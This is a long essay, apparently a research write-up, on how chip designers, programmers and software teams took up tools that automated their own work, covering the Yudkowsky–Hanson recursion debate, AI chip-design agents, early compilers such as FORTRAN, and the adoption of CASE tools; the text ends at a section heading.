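Each designer's output has risen seventeenfold, yet the team has nearly doubled, because a team grows whenever complexity grows faster than output per person. Small differences in these growth rates matter a lot over a decade. Intel's transistor counts grew by about 36.5% a year from the 8086 to the Pentium, and at that rate the team would reach only about 132.

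Logic designers' work also changed, and they came to spend their time writing code, much like programmers. The work of checking designs grew until microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers. The 2001 roadmap raised the problem that software accounted for 80% of the cost of developing embedded systems, the computers inside other products. Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002) describes a pattern in which each advance in automation solved one problem and led to more complicated designs, which brought new problems.

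The pressure on design teams has continued. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* uses estimates from the consultancy IBS to argue that the cost of developing a chip almost tripled between two recent manufacturing generations, 7nm and 5nm. It also warns of a shortage of engineers. The article argues for more productive tools, so its figures need some caution, but they are consistent with the worked example.

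### Would Intel miss its new computers?

Chip design looks like a clear case of sustained feedback, since engineers use computers to design the chips for better computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the future of AI, proposed a way to test how strong this feedback is, as part of a longer debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that they could use but not copy.

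Yudkowsky guessed "not all that much" in either case. If chips normally doubled in power every 18 months, the old computers might stretch this to 19 months and the future ones might shorten it to 17. He thought computing was a small expense for Intel compared with salaries and factories, and that it wasn't what limited the company's research. But he had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from people who had.

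For comparison, he imagined engineers whose minds ran as software on the chips they designed. Let *y* be the amount of thinking time they have experienced. If the speed of chips grows exponentially with thinking time, and thinking time passes at the speed of the chips, then in suitable units

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

This reaches infinity at the finite time *C*. In Yudkowsky's rough version, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on, so the whole series would take three years if no physical limit intervened. He used this scenario, which he didn't consider realistic, to show how much stronger the feedback becomes when computers do the thinking than when people use them as tools.

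Readers objected in the comments. One, GenericThinker, argued that a chip with billions of transistors has to be simulated before manufacture, and that 1998 computers couldn't do this. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers, and that the cost would still be small for such a company.

The most informative reply came from a commenter, Jed, who had worked at Intel and spent two years in process engineering, which develops manufacturing methods. Jed thought progress was roughly proportional to computing power. To make a chip fast, engineers look for the paths where signals take longest, and better physical simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. He said linking more computers would not always help, because few people could write software that divided such work efficiently. When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Jed guessed that a design cycle would run hundreds of times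 faster with computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky said he hadn't known how heavily Intel depended on physical simulation.

Jed's number is hard to believe. Designers also have to decide what to build, write the code and work out why a test failed, and much of that work would take just as long with faster computers. Jed also assumed that the development of new manufacturing processes, which determines how many transistors fit on a chip, would not speed up. If so, computers from the future would give Intel better designs sooner but would not make transistors shrink any faster, which puts Jed's position closer to Yudkowsky's than it first appears.

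Nobody has run the experiment, but Intel and IBM have published relevant evidence. Intel's engineers credit the growth in computing power since the 1990s with a "very significant productivity gain". Simulating the RTL code used more than 80% of their computing. According to Darringer and colleagues, an IBM workstation of the 1990s could simulate 350 clock cycles a second for a processor with a million transistors, but only 10 for an eight-processor system with 128 million. At the slower rate, simulating one second of the operation of a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second would take more than three years.

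However, this kind of simulation is easy to divide among computers. Intel sent separate tests to idle workstations around the world, taking advantage of time zones, and IBM ran a billion simulated ticks in a weekend on large groups of workstations. If computers improved 32-fold in ten years, Intel could replace each new machine with about 32 old ones for this work, as long as the design fitted in their memory. That supports Yudkowsky's reply to GenericThinker but does little to answer Jed's point about physical simulation.

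Chip makers could also simulate designs on specially built machines. IBM's Engineering Verification Engine simulated a multiprocessor at 250 to 1,000 ticks a second, compared with half a tick a second on an IBM mainframe. For the Pentium, Intel used machines from the supplier Quickturn to imitate the chip at hundreds of thousands of ticks a second, fast enough to run real programs before the chip was made. If Intel had had only old computers, it would surely have relied on such machines more.

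Outdated software might have hurt chip design more than outdated hardware. Kahng and colleagues tested versions of a leading placement and routing program released between 2010 and 2015. On three designs for an older manufacturing process, the 2010 version produced wires that were 13% longer on average than the 2015 version's, and the chips used 9% more power. On a newer process, the 2010 version could not complete the one design they tried, leaving more than 5,000 violations of the factory's design rules. Much of the tools' progress had gone into handling new processes, which kept chip design possible but did not necessarily make it faster.

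An estimate of one month's delay in eighteen therefore seems too low for complex designs, and a hundredfold change seems far too high. The feedback is real, but each new generation of chips still depends on people and factories.

### AI as a chip designer

AI could change this, because it can take over some of the decisions that earlier tools left to engineers. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built AlphaChip, which learns by trial and error to arrange the large blocks on a chip. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that AlphaChip has produced layouts for three generations of the processors that run Google's AI. Google is therefore using its AI to design hardware for its AI, much as IBM once used its computers to design their successors.

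DeepMind calls the layouts "superhuman". Chip design researchers including Andrew Kahng and Igor Markov have disputed whether the method beats conventional software in a fair comparison. Google's researchers have replied that the critics did not train the system properly. Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough for production, but not whether another method would have done as well.

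Synopsys, one of the largest suppliers of design tools, sells DSO.ai, which searches for good settings for the design software. The company says customers have used it to send more than 100 designs to production, with productivity more than three times as high and power use up to 25% lower. These are the seller's own figures, and the 25% is the best case.

Researchers at Berkeley have used AI to invent part of a processor's logic. Their system, ArchAgent, is built on DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. They applied it to cache replacement, the rule for what a processor discards when its small, fast memory is full. In two days, ArchAgent found a rule that made the processor 5.3% faster than the best earlier rule did on samples of Google's workloads. On an older set of tests that researchers had already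 worked on extensively, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, said people still provided a lot of guidance and most of the high-level ideas.

Markov thinks many of the best uses of AI are in more mundane tasks. Engineers often describe a chip's power wiring in ordinary language, and someone then has to turn that description into precise instructions. AI has cut that step from a couple of days to a couple of hours, although an engineer still has to check the result. He thinks AI has so far let teams do more without making them smaller.

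*Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, July 2026) assesses how close AI agents were to doing the whole job of an engineer who develops chip design tools. One of its three working examples is an agent that arranges the large blocks on a chip, following written principles from expert designers. On two test chips, its layouts had less total signal delay beyond the permitted limit than those of a human designer or two commercial programs. On the larger chip, the total was 140 nanoseconds, compared with 322 for the human and 356 for the better of the commercial programs. However, the agent's wires were longer than in any of those three layouts, and two chips are a small sample.

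The other two examples matter more for feedback, because the agents improved the design software itself. One agent rewrote parts of an open-source placement program, and the new versions produced shorter wires on several designs. The other made changes across the whole software package, and the resulting chips used less power and could run faster. If such improvements continue, AI will help write the software used to design the chips it runs on.

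Ghose and colleagues found no agent that could take an idea from the research literature, build it into chip design software, test it on realistic chips and judge whether it was a real improvement. A full test of each change takes too long to run at every step, and faster tests can mislead. Agents also didn't accumulate knowledge over months of experiments as a human researcher does. The researchers suspect that the missing systems around the AI models are now more of a limit than the models themselves.

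Design agents may also bring tool-making back inside the chip companies for a while. Semiconductor Engineering's *Creating Agentic EDA Methodologies* argues that only the big chip makers can currently build agents that turn a specification into a finished design, since they have the data from past projects and the most to gain. It predicts that once competitors catch up, the tool suppliers will probably take over the technology and sell it to everyone.

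## Compilers and the programmers who resisted them

Programmers started leaving the writing of machine instructions to compilers about 25 years before chip designers made a similar change. In the 1980s, chip designers began writing code and letting software choose the gates. Programmers wrote the first compilers, which took over work that programmers had been doing, so the case shows how technical staff behave when they can automate their own trade.

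### One line of algebra

A computer of the early 1950s could do little more than fetch a number from memory, do simple arithmetic on it, store the result or jump to a different instruction. Programmers spelled out every step. Some wrote the steps as numbers. Others used assembly language, which has a short name for each instruction and lets programmers name memory locations, but they still had to write about one line per step.

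IBM's FORTRAN language, released in 1957, let them write algebra instead. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, give this example, which calculates one root of a quadratic equation:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

One asterisk means multiplication, two mean a power, and SQRTF is the square root. A programmer working by hand on the IBM 704, the computer for which IBM designed FORTRAN, would have written something like this:

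1. Fetch A.
2. Multiply it by C.
3. Store the product in a spare location.
4. Fetch B.
5. Divide it by 2.
6. Store the result in another spare location.
7. Multiply the result by itself.
8. Subtract the product from step 3.
9. Jump to the square root routine and come back.
10. Subtract the result from step 6.
11. Divide by A.
12. Store the answer in ROOT.

The programmer had to notice that B/2 occurs twice, choose a location to store it, and not reuse that location before step 10. The FORTRAN compiler did this automatically. It calculated B/2 once and squared it by multiplication instead of using the slower routine for powers.

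One early IBM calculator read intermediate results from long loops of punched paper tape. When a program kept failing at regular intervals, the staff eventually found that somebody had glued the tape into a Möbius strip, so the machine read every number backwards on every other pass.

### Hopper's A-0

Grace Hopper, a mathematician, worked for the company that made the UNIVAC computer. Programmers there kept routines for common calculations and copied them by hand into each new program. Each routine's line numbers started at 0, so a programmer who inserted one at line 200 had to add 200 to every line reference inside it. According to Hopper's *Keynote Address* (1978), programmers were bad at both adding and copying. A handwritten 4 could turn into a delta, UNIVAC's symbol for a space, and a B into 13.

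Between October 1951 and May 1952, Hopper wrote a program, A-0, to do copying and adding, because those were the tasks the computer did best. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* (1980), she says she watched herself put a program together and made the computer do the same.

The user gave A-0 a list of "call words", one for each routine in a library on tape, and specified where each routine would find its inputs and leave its results. A-0 fetched the routines, corrected their line numbers and placed them one after another. It could easily handle a jump back to an earlier routine, because it had recorded where that routine was. A jump forward was harder, because A-0 had not yet placed the routine it led to. Hopper took her solution from basketball, where she used to pass the ball to a teammate, run ahead and get it back. A-0 directed the jump to a reserved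 spot at the end of memory and left a note there for the missing routine. When A-0 reached that routine, it added a second jump from the reserved spot to the routine.

Programmers today would call most of what A-0 did linking, the joining of ready-made pieces of code. It couldn't translate a formula into instructions. Hopper agreed that it wasn't a compiler in the later sense, and said she used the word because the program compiled material from a library.

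Few people were interested at first. Hopper took 200 copies of her paper to a conference in Pittsburgh in May 1952 and brought about 100 home. People often told her that a computer could only do arithmetic and lacked the imagination to write programs. She replied that a person had already put the imagination into the program that did the writing.

A successor, A-2, used a shorter notation in which `ADD 00X 00Y 00Z` meant *x* + *y* = *z*. The chemical company DuPont was the first customer to try it, followed by the Army Map Service and the Census Bureau. Hopper found her own managers about as hard to persuade as the customers. In 1955 her group asked for money to build a compiler for business programs in English, and showed that a small trial version could also take French and German words. The programmers considered this a trivial substitution, but the managers thought it obvious that a computer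 built in Philadelphia couldn't understand French, and her group spent four months assuring them that it would only use English. In the Computer History Museum interview, Hopper says the English-language project might not have happened without the backing of three customers: US Steel, Westinghouse and Metropolitan Life.

### Why FORTRAN had to be fast

John Backus, a programmer at IBM, proposed FORTRAN to his manager in late 1953. Backus says in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that cost was one of his main reasons. The programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If the two costs were equal and debugging took half the computer's time, writing and correcting programs accounted for three quarters of the total cost.

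Programmers had already tried several systems that promised to make their work easier, and most of these slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. The slowness was partly unavoidable on older machines because they had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers. Programs spent most of their time doing this arithmetic in software, so a clumsy system added little to the delay. The 704 did it in hardware, about ten times as fast, which made a system's inefficiencies obvious.

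Backus's team thought FORTRAN would succeed only if its programs ran almost as fast as handwritten ones on virtually every job. The team believed that acceptance would be "in serious danger" if FORTRAN programs ran only half as fast in the first months. It treated the language as the easy part and put most of its effort into the compiler.

Much of that effort went into handling tables of numbers. Suppose a table has columns of 20 numbers and the computer stores it one column after another. The third number in each column is then at positions 3, 23, 43 and so on. A simple compiler would work out each position from the row and column, which takes a multiplication every time. A good programmer would add 20 to the previous position. The FORTRAN compiler analysed the loops in a program to find where it could do the same. It also moved calculations out of a loop if they gave the same result on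 every pass.

The positions went into index registers, small stores inside the processor, of which the 704 had only three. The compiler first produced a program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. It then simulated the program's path, choosing at random at each branch, to estimate which parts would run most often. Finally, it assigned the three real registers so that most of the swapping happened in parts that seldom ran. The compiler often surprised the team by rearranging instructions in ways they wouldn't have thought of as programmers. Backus believed that no other compiler optimised loops and tables as well until the middle or late 1960s.

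For more than two years, IBM kept expecting to finish its Fortran compiler within another six months. Backus and colleagues put the work at 18 person-years, while a text from the period on the programming history site hopl.info gives a figure of about 25.

Backus and colleagues describe an early job in which a programmer, after a one-day course and some time with the manual, wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found the faulty statement, rewrote it and compiled the program again. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time to debug, and that the hand-written program wouldn't have run noticeably faster. The team admitted that one job, chosen by the system's own developers, was weak evidence. Over a wider set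 of programs, they estimated that FORTRAN cut coding time by a factor of 4 to 20.

### How fast FORTRAN spread

IBM began distributing FORTRAN to users of its 704 computer in April 1957. One of the first copies reached a Westinghouse laboratory as an unlabelled box of about 2,000 punched cards, with no instructions. The staff guessed that it was the FORTRAN compiler and tried it on a test program. The compiler reported a missing comma. After the staff added the comma, the program printed 28 pages of results, correct except for a few layout errors.

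A year later, in April 1958, a survey of 26 sites with a 704 found that over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. Many used it for 80% or more of their work, and almost all used it for some of their work. Backus quotes these results from a report he wrote that November. By the autumn there were about 60 sites, and FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for their 704s.

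That is very fast adoption, but the figures are easy to exaggerate. The 80% describes "many" sites, not the typical one, and the survey covered users of a single IBM model. The share of instructions is also a poor measure of how programmers spent their time. At ten instructions per FORTRAN statement, which is within the range that Backus and colleagues found, 100 statements would produce as many instructions as 1,000 lines of assembly language. If programmers wrote both, FORTRAN would account for half of the instructions but only 9% of the lines they wrote.

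### The "priesthood" and the price of machine time

In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus describes many programmers as a "priesthood" who guarded skills they thought too complex for ordinary people. They welcomed simple tools for their clerical drudgery, but met more ambitious plans with "hostility and derision" because they were sure no mechanical process could match the inventiveness needed to write an efficient program.

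Part of the resistance was surely pride. In 1954 two programmers, J. H. Brown and John W. Carr, reported that some professionals strongly opposed even the use of decimal numbers, arguing that outsiders shouldn't be instructing the machine. Letting people type 25 instead of 11001 takes very little computer time, so efficiency is a poor explanation for that objection.

Backus's main example is less convincing. J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a compiler for algebra running at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by January 1954, and other programmers almost completely ignored it. Backus blames the priesthood of programmers, but the compiler ran only on Whirlwind, a one-of-a-kind computer, and slowed programs by a factor of about ten. Elsewhere in the essay, Backus says that a good system for such a machine could easily stay obscure. Many of the 18 sites with an IBM 701 used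 Speedcoding, a slow and clumsy system he had written for that machine, so programmers would evidently put up with a slow tool if it was useful.

Backus's own cost figures can be used to check whether the resistance made economic sense. Suppose that a computer centre spends $100, half on programmers and half on the machine, and that debugging takes half of the machine's time. Suppose also that a compiler cuts the work of writing and debugging to a fifth, which was the FORTRAN team's goal. The cost of the same work would then be:

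| Method | Programmers | Debugging runs | Finished programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $50 | $25 | $25 | $100 |
| Compiler, equally fast code | $10 | $5 | $25 | $40 |
| Compiler, code at half speed | $10 | $10 | $50 | $70 |
| Compiler, code at a fifth of the speed | $10 | $25 | $125 | $160 |

The programmers who rejected the older systems were therefore right about the cost, at least for an average mix of work. But code that ran half as fast as hand-written code would have saved money, and it would still have saved a little if debugging had taken only a quarter of the machine's time. The FORTRAN team nevertheless expected users to reject a compiler that produced such code.

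Pride may explain some of that gap. Averages may explain some too, because they can hide cases like a program that runs every night for a year, which costs far more in machine time than in writing. A centre whose computer was already busy around the clock also couldn't run everything at half speed without renting a second one. Customers had also heard too many extravagant claims, and when Backus's team toured the companies that had ordered a 704, most listeners didn't believe the compiled code would be efficient.

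Most of the resistance to compilers faded within about a year of FORTRAN's release, which suggests that programmers had objected more to slow compiled code than to losing status. If they had mainly wanted to protect their status, a compiler that produced fast code should have alarmed them more than one that produced slow code.

### Customers first, operating systems last

United Aircraft, an IBM customer, was the first organisation to do productive work with FORTRAN. It had lent IBM its programmer Roy Nutt, who wrote the parts that handled input and output. In the summer of 1956 he took an unfinished version back to United Aircraft, which used it until the full system was ready in early 1957. MIT and the Livermore nuclear laboratory also lent people to the project, so producer and customer were not clearly separate.

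FORTRAN suited these customers because it was a language for calculation. Early users wrote programs for reactor shielding, helicopter design and weather prediction. Engineers with no computer experience could learn it in a one- to three-day course.

FORTRAN was much less useful to the people who had made it. Thornburg (1996) notes in *Fortran 1 "Programmer's Reference Manual" published 15 Oct 1956* that IBM's team wrote the compiler in assembly language. It came to about 24,000 instructions. A compiler mostly reads and sorts text, and the first version of FORTRAN had few facilities for that. By the late 1950s, according to hopl.info, IBM had more than 120 programmers in the department that wrote compilers, assemblers and similar software. FORTRAN automated little of these programmers' core work, although they knew the language best.

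Programmers who resisted compilers went on using assembly language for years. In 1961 IBM began programming SABRE, a reservation system for American Airlines. Zepcevski (2012), in *Complexity & Verification*, found that IBM chose an assembly language called SCAT even though FORTRAN was available on the project's computer. She found no record of any debate and argues that everyone took the choice for granted. SABRE had to answer travel agents immediately, and its memory was so scarce that programmers packed a flight, an airport and the reason for a delay into a single small unit of storage. The high-level languages of the time, which hide the machine's individual instructions, didn't allow this kind of packing.

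Operating systems, which manage a computer's hardware and run other programs on it, had the same requirements. Four well-known ones show how gradually their authors gave up assembly language:

| Operating system | Developer | Date | Main language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master Control Program (MCP) | Burroughs | Early 1960s | ESPOL, a version of ALGOL |
| OS/360 | IBM | First released in 1966 | Assembly language |
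| Multics | MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs | Begun in 1965, in general use at MIT from 1969 | PL/I |
| Unix | Bell Labs | Rewritten in 1973 | C |

Burroughs was the first to write its operating system in a high-level language, because it had designed the computer around ALGOL, a language for describing calculations, so compiled code ran well on it. Nine years after IBM made the most successful compiler of the 1950s, it wrote its most important operating system, OS/360, in assembly language. One reason was that PL/I, its new general-purpose language, was still in development when the work began. But the project was enormous, and Fred Brooks, who managed it, later estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years.

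Brooks also compared the results with those from Multics in his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Programmers on the central parts of OS/360 had each produced 600 to 800 finished instructions a year. Multics programmers each produced about 1,200 lines of PL/I a year, and one line was equivalent to three to five handwritten instructions. Brooks concluded that a suitable high-level language could make programmers up to five times as productive. The comparison is only a rough guide because the two projects differed in many other ways.

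The best-known measurement of the overhead of compiled code comes from Unix. Its creators, Dennis Ritchie and Ken Thompson, reported in 1974 that the C version was about a third larger than the old assembly-language version. Part of the increase came from new features, including the ability to run several programs at once, so the switch to C alone added less than a third.

After FORTRAN's release, it took around five years for Burroughs to write an operating system in a high-level language, and 16 years for Unix to be written in one. Caution about efficiency partly explains the producers' delay, as it did the customers'. Zepcevski thinks that cheaper memory and faster machines eventually made the objections obsolete, and that newer languages such as C helped by giving programmers control over the details of the hardware. IBM's system programmers had inside knowledge of the technology but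 weren't quick to use it, because their work was the hardest kind to automate with it.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers look like ideal candidates for sustained feedback because a compiler is itself a program. A compiler written in the language it translates can compile its own source code. Backus credits Corrado Böhm with the first description of such a compiler, published in 1954. An improved compiler of this kind could improve itself, and Yudkowsky later used this possibility as an example in the debate about AI.

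Suppose that a team has an old compiler that produces slow code. They write the source code for a new one, with optimisations that make any program run twice as fast, and then compile that source three times:

| Pass | Compiler that does the work | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old compiler | 60 minutes | New compiler, running slowly |
| 2 | New compiler, running slowly | 60 minutes | New compiler, running at full speed |
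| 3 | New compiler, running at full speed | 30 minutes | An exact copy of itself |

After the first pass, the new compiler can apply all of the optimisations but runs slowly, because the old compiler produced its code. The second pass applies the optimisations to the new compiler itself, so it runs twice as fast. The third pass applies the same optimisations to the same source, so it produces the same compiler as the second, as would any later pass.

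The gain stops because a compiler's output depends on the rules in its source code, and running those rules faster doesn't add new ones. To improve it further, somebody has to think of a new optimisation and write it. The gain stops so reliably that the developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this as a test. They build the compiler three times, and if the second and third versions differ, something has gone wrong.

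A faster compiler might still help its developers think of improvements sooner, since they would spend less time waiting. In the job with 47 statements, the programmer spent four hours writing the program and compiled it twice, at about six minutes each time, so an instantaneous compiler would have saved roughly 12 minutes. Switching to FORTRAN saved much more, cutting the writing time from three days to four hours, but a programmer can make that switch only once.

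Backus didn't think the languages that followed FORTRAN had repeated the gain. In 1978 he called them increasingly complex elaborations of the same style and complained that programmers were still using weak tools. He was promoting a different style of programming, so he had a reason to be harsh. He gave the same explanation as in the 1950s, that far more powerful languages would already be in use if somebody could make them run efficiently.

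### More programmers

Compilers did not put programmers out of work. Zepcevski cites an estimate that the number of computing professionals grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 30,000 in 1960, or by about 25% a year. That estimate includes people who weren't programmers, and she notes that another historian gives only 1,400 programmers in the United States for 1959, but 120,000 for 1966. The counts are unreliable, but both show rapid growth. They probably leave out many engineers and scientists who learned FORTRAN to solve their own problems and never thought of themselves as programmers.

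Compilers made it cheaper to write a program and easier to learn how, and Zepcevski argues that their success increased the demand for programmers. They weren't the only cause, since the number of computers was rising too. Employers wanted more and larger programs than before, and IBM gave 50 computers to universities partly to help train people to write them.

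## Software engineering tools of the 1980s and 1990s

Programmers using compilers still had to work out what a program should do and how its parts should fit together. In the 1980s, suppliers began selling tools for that work under the name computer-aided software engineering (CASE). Worldwide sales almost quadrupled between 1987 and 1990, to an estimated $750 million a year, according to *The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991). But many developers hardly used the tools their employers had bought.

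Most of the evidence comes from the computer departments of banks, insurers, manufacturers and public bodies, which wrote software for their own organisations. Because these developers hadn't made the tools, the evidence tests only whether technical people will readily automate their own work when given the tools to do it, which is a narrower question than whether a producer adopts its own product early.

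### From diagrams to code

To design a program for handling a company's orders, an analyst with a CASE tool would first draw a data flow diagram, in which an arrow labelled "order" might run from the customer to a step called "approve order". A second diagram would show how the data was related, for example that one customer could have many orders. The tool stored every name and definition in a shared database, called the data dictionary or repository.

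The tool could then check the diagrams against each other. If "approve order" needed the customer's credit limit and nothing in the design stored one, the tool would report the mistake, which could have gone unnoticed for months on paper. Some tools could also generate code from the finished design, such as code for the database layout and the screens that clerks would fill in.

Few products did all of this well. "Upper" or front-end CASE tools helped with planning, analysis and design, and "lower" or back-end tools helped with writing the program. Integrated tools were meant to cover all of these stages. Most cost about £4,000 per user.

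### The assimilation gap

Swanson quotes the information systems researchers Fichman and Kemerer, who in 1999 defined the assimilation gap as the difference between the patterns of cumulative acquisition and cumulative deployment. They compared whole curves because the gap changes over time. For example, if 100 firms buy a CASE tool over four years and only 20 use it on most of their projects by the end, the gap at that point is 80 firms. The tool would look like a success on a sales chart but close to a failure on a chart of routine use.

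A gap between purchases and use can come from delay as well as from buyers giving up. If 25 firms buy a tool each year and each needs two years to put it into routine use, 100 firms will have bought it after four years but only 50 will be using it. If no more firms buy it, all 100 will be using it two years later. Much of the early gap with CASE could have been this kind of delay, because if sales grew steadily between 1987 and 1990, more than 40% of the sales in those four years came in 1990.

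*How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) gives the best-known figures on CASE tool use. One year after introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used, though not to capacity. Kemerer took these figures from another study and doesn't explain how that study counted tools, so they deserve less weight than they usually get. He also cites a survey of 63 leading organisations, of which only 24% used CASE.

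Jones's own survey is easier to interpret. Butler Cox, the consultancy where Jones worked, ran a programme that tracked its members' productivity in software development, and 75 member organisations answered his questionnaire. Of these, 88% reported some use of CASE, but the tools supported only 27% of the development workload. Jones also cites an American survey of 300 organisations, which found that 80% used CASE, for 10% of the workload. He counted project-management software as CASE, which may be one reason his 88% is so much higher than Kemerer's 24%.

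Later studies suggest that the gap between buying CASE tools and using them was more than a delay. Howard and Rai (1993), in *Promise and problems*, wrote to 2,740 computer departments in the United States and found that CASE was very widely purchased but rarely in everyday use. Smyth (1997), in *CASE*, cites earlier research that found about a third of buyers abandoned their package within two years. The main contrary evidence is MacDonell (1993), in *Software Development, CASE Tools and 4GLs*, a survey of about 750 New Zealand organisations that found a "high degree of product penetration". But an organisation can have a product without using it much.

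### The cost of learning

Kemerer's explanation was that managers misjudged the learning curve. They assumed output would stay level while staff learned a tool and then rise. Research at more than 60 sites that had adopted new technologies suggested that performance usually falls below its old level at first.

Estimates varied of how long the initial fall in output would last after adopting CASE tools. One consultancy expected recovery to take about six months and another more than a year, while a mixture of tools from different suppliers might take more than two years. Yet in one survey, over a third of back-end tool users claimed full proficiency within one or two months. The trade publication *CASE Outlook* advised managers to plan for half the normal output for six months, normal output for the next six, and a gain of 30% to 50% after that.

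For a team that normally completes 100 units of work a month, this advice works out as follows:

- After six months at 50 units a month, the team is 300 units behind.
- After a year, it is still 300 units behind.
- It then gains 30 to 50 units a month, and catches up after another six to ten months.

The team therefore breaks even 18 to 22 months after it starts, not counting the price of the tool. A manager who reviewed the purchase after a year would see a 25% fall in output. If *CASE Outlook* was right, many of the buyers who gave up within two years did so shortly before they would have broken even.

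Software teams also get few chances to learn. In the traditional "80% curve", which researchers developed for factory work, the cost of a unit falls by 20% each time total output doubles. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. A factory can make eight circuit boards quickly, but a software team whose projects take 12 to 18 months each would need 8 to 12 years to complete eight.

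Learning can also fade. Kemerer adapted a model in which knowledge at the end of a period is *K*_*t* = λ*K*_(*t*−1) + *q*_*t*, where *q*_*t* is the period's output and λ is the share of earlier knowledge that survives. If λ were 0.9 a month, a team that stopped using the tool for six months would keep 53% of what it had learned. Departments built large systems infrequently, and a new project often had a different team.

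All of this is plausible but was mostly theory. Kemerer acknowledged that nobody had published data on the learning curve for CASE tools, and most departments didn't keep the records needed to draw one. *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* calls the burden of learning a "knowledge barrier" and cites the suggestion that many organisations put off adopting a technology until the barrier comes down. That might explain why a firm would wait to buy CASE tools, but not why so many firms bought them and then didn't use them.

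### Did the tools help?

Alternatively, developers may have tried the tools and correctly concluded that they weren't much good. Jones checked this against Butler Cox's records of past projects, comparing CASE projects with 507 projects that reported no CASE tools. He measured output in function points, which count what a program does for its users instead of how many lines of code it contains.

| Tools used | Projects | Function points per person-month |
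|---|---|---|
| Any CASE tool | 320 | Almost 10% fewer |
| Analyst workbench (diagrams and design) | 8 | About 25% fewer |
| Programmer workbench | 140 | Fewer |
| Code generator | 30 | At least 55% more |

The diagramming tools seem to have slowed developers down. Code generators made them much faster and reduced errors per function point by about a third. Fourth-generation languages, in which a programmer describes a report or a screen and the system determines the steps, gave a similar benefit. Teams on another 28 projects combined a fourth-generation language with an analyst workbench and did far better than the eight teams that had only the workbench.

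These comparisons have obvious weaknesses. Eight projects is a small sample, the CASE projects were about a third larger than the others and under more time pressure, and Jones blames the poor result for programmer workbenches mainly on the kind of project that used them. But the difference between drawing tools and code generators is large, and it makes sense because a code generator removes work that somebody would otherwise have to do. A diagramming tool may improve the design, but the developer still has to think of the design and also has to enter it into the tool. On CASE projects, design effort rose by nearly 25%.

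However, departments favoured other CASE tools over the ones that saved the most labour. Howard and Rai found that diagramming aids were used most, and only 30 of the 320 CASE projects in Jones's data used a code generator. This may be partly because the tools fit poorly with existing systems. Jones found little support for connecting CASE tools to the languages departments already used, which could restrict the tools to new systems.

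Smyth's case study shows how limited even a successful adoption could be. The supplier of the Systems Engineer package recommended Queensland's Department of Natural Resources as a model customer. The department's developers liked the package for recording requirements and sharing specifications, but they found its links to database and coding tools inadequate and used it only for the early stages of development. The department also required them to use it, so how much they used it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

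How much the tools helped also depended on how well a team already worked. At CCHA Housing, a British housing association, each developer built a separate model of the data, and the staff later had to merge the models and sort out the duplicates. The association blamed itself for not appointing a database administrator at the start. Jones concluded that CASE could make a good process more efficient but couldn't create one.

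### Late projects and satisfied users

*The effective use of automated application development tools* (Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, 1997), the most detailed study of CASE in use, followed more than 100 software projects at 15 large North American companies over four years. It surveyed developers at several stages, managers at the start and end, and users about six months after each system went into operation. The results come from the 57 projects that the companies finished.

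Developers used the tools less than the researchers had expected, and less for building and testing programs than for designing them. Projects that made more use of lower CASE tools were more likely to finish late. Use of these tools accounted for about a fifth of the variation in delays, although the researchers had schedule data for only 29 projects. Using the tools had no direct effect on labour costs or user satisfaction.

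On average, developers received less than two days of training on a tool, often months before they needed it. Teams with more of this training had happier users but even longer delays. Among teams that also had general training in development methods and project management, those that used the tools more had shorter delays and happier users.

Guinan and colleagues think developers may have turned against CASE because its benefits were hard for them to see. A developer notices a missed deadline immediately, but may never hear that users are pleased half a year later. The data dictionary had the same problem, since somebody had to fill it with definitions long before it was useful. At a French regional bank, Crédit Agricole d'Île-de-France, the benefit showed up in maintenance, which fell from 500 to 100 hours a month over three years. The bank attributed part of the drop to its own quality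 controls.

This explanation fits the developers' behaviour, but it assumes the benefits existed. Most of the organisations in Jones's survey had hoped for less maintenance too, and were disappointed. Of ten possible benefits, including faster development and a smaller staff, only improving the skills of existing staff exceeded expectations.

Guinan and colleagues also overstate their most encouraging result. They credit teams that combined CASE tools with structured methods, which are set procedures for analysing and designing a system, with a "50 percent performance improvement". But they found that the use of tools and methods accounted for 51% of the variation in managers' ratings and 58% of the variation in delays. Neither figure is a 50% improvement, and delays got longer as use increased.

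Some developers said in interviews that there was too much excitement about CASE, and they were less willing to use it even when they expected it to improve their work. Others wanted to try it. CCHA Housing, which couldn't afford high salaries, advertised its CASE tools as a reason to work there.

### A slower start than FORTRAN's

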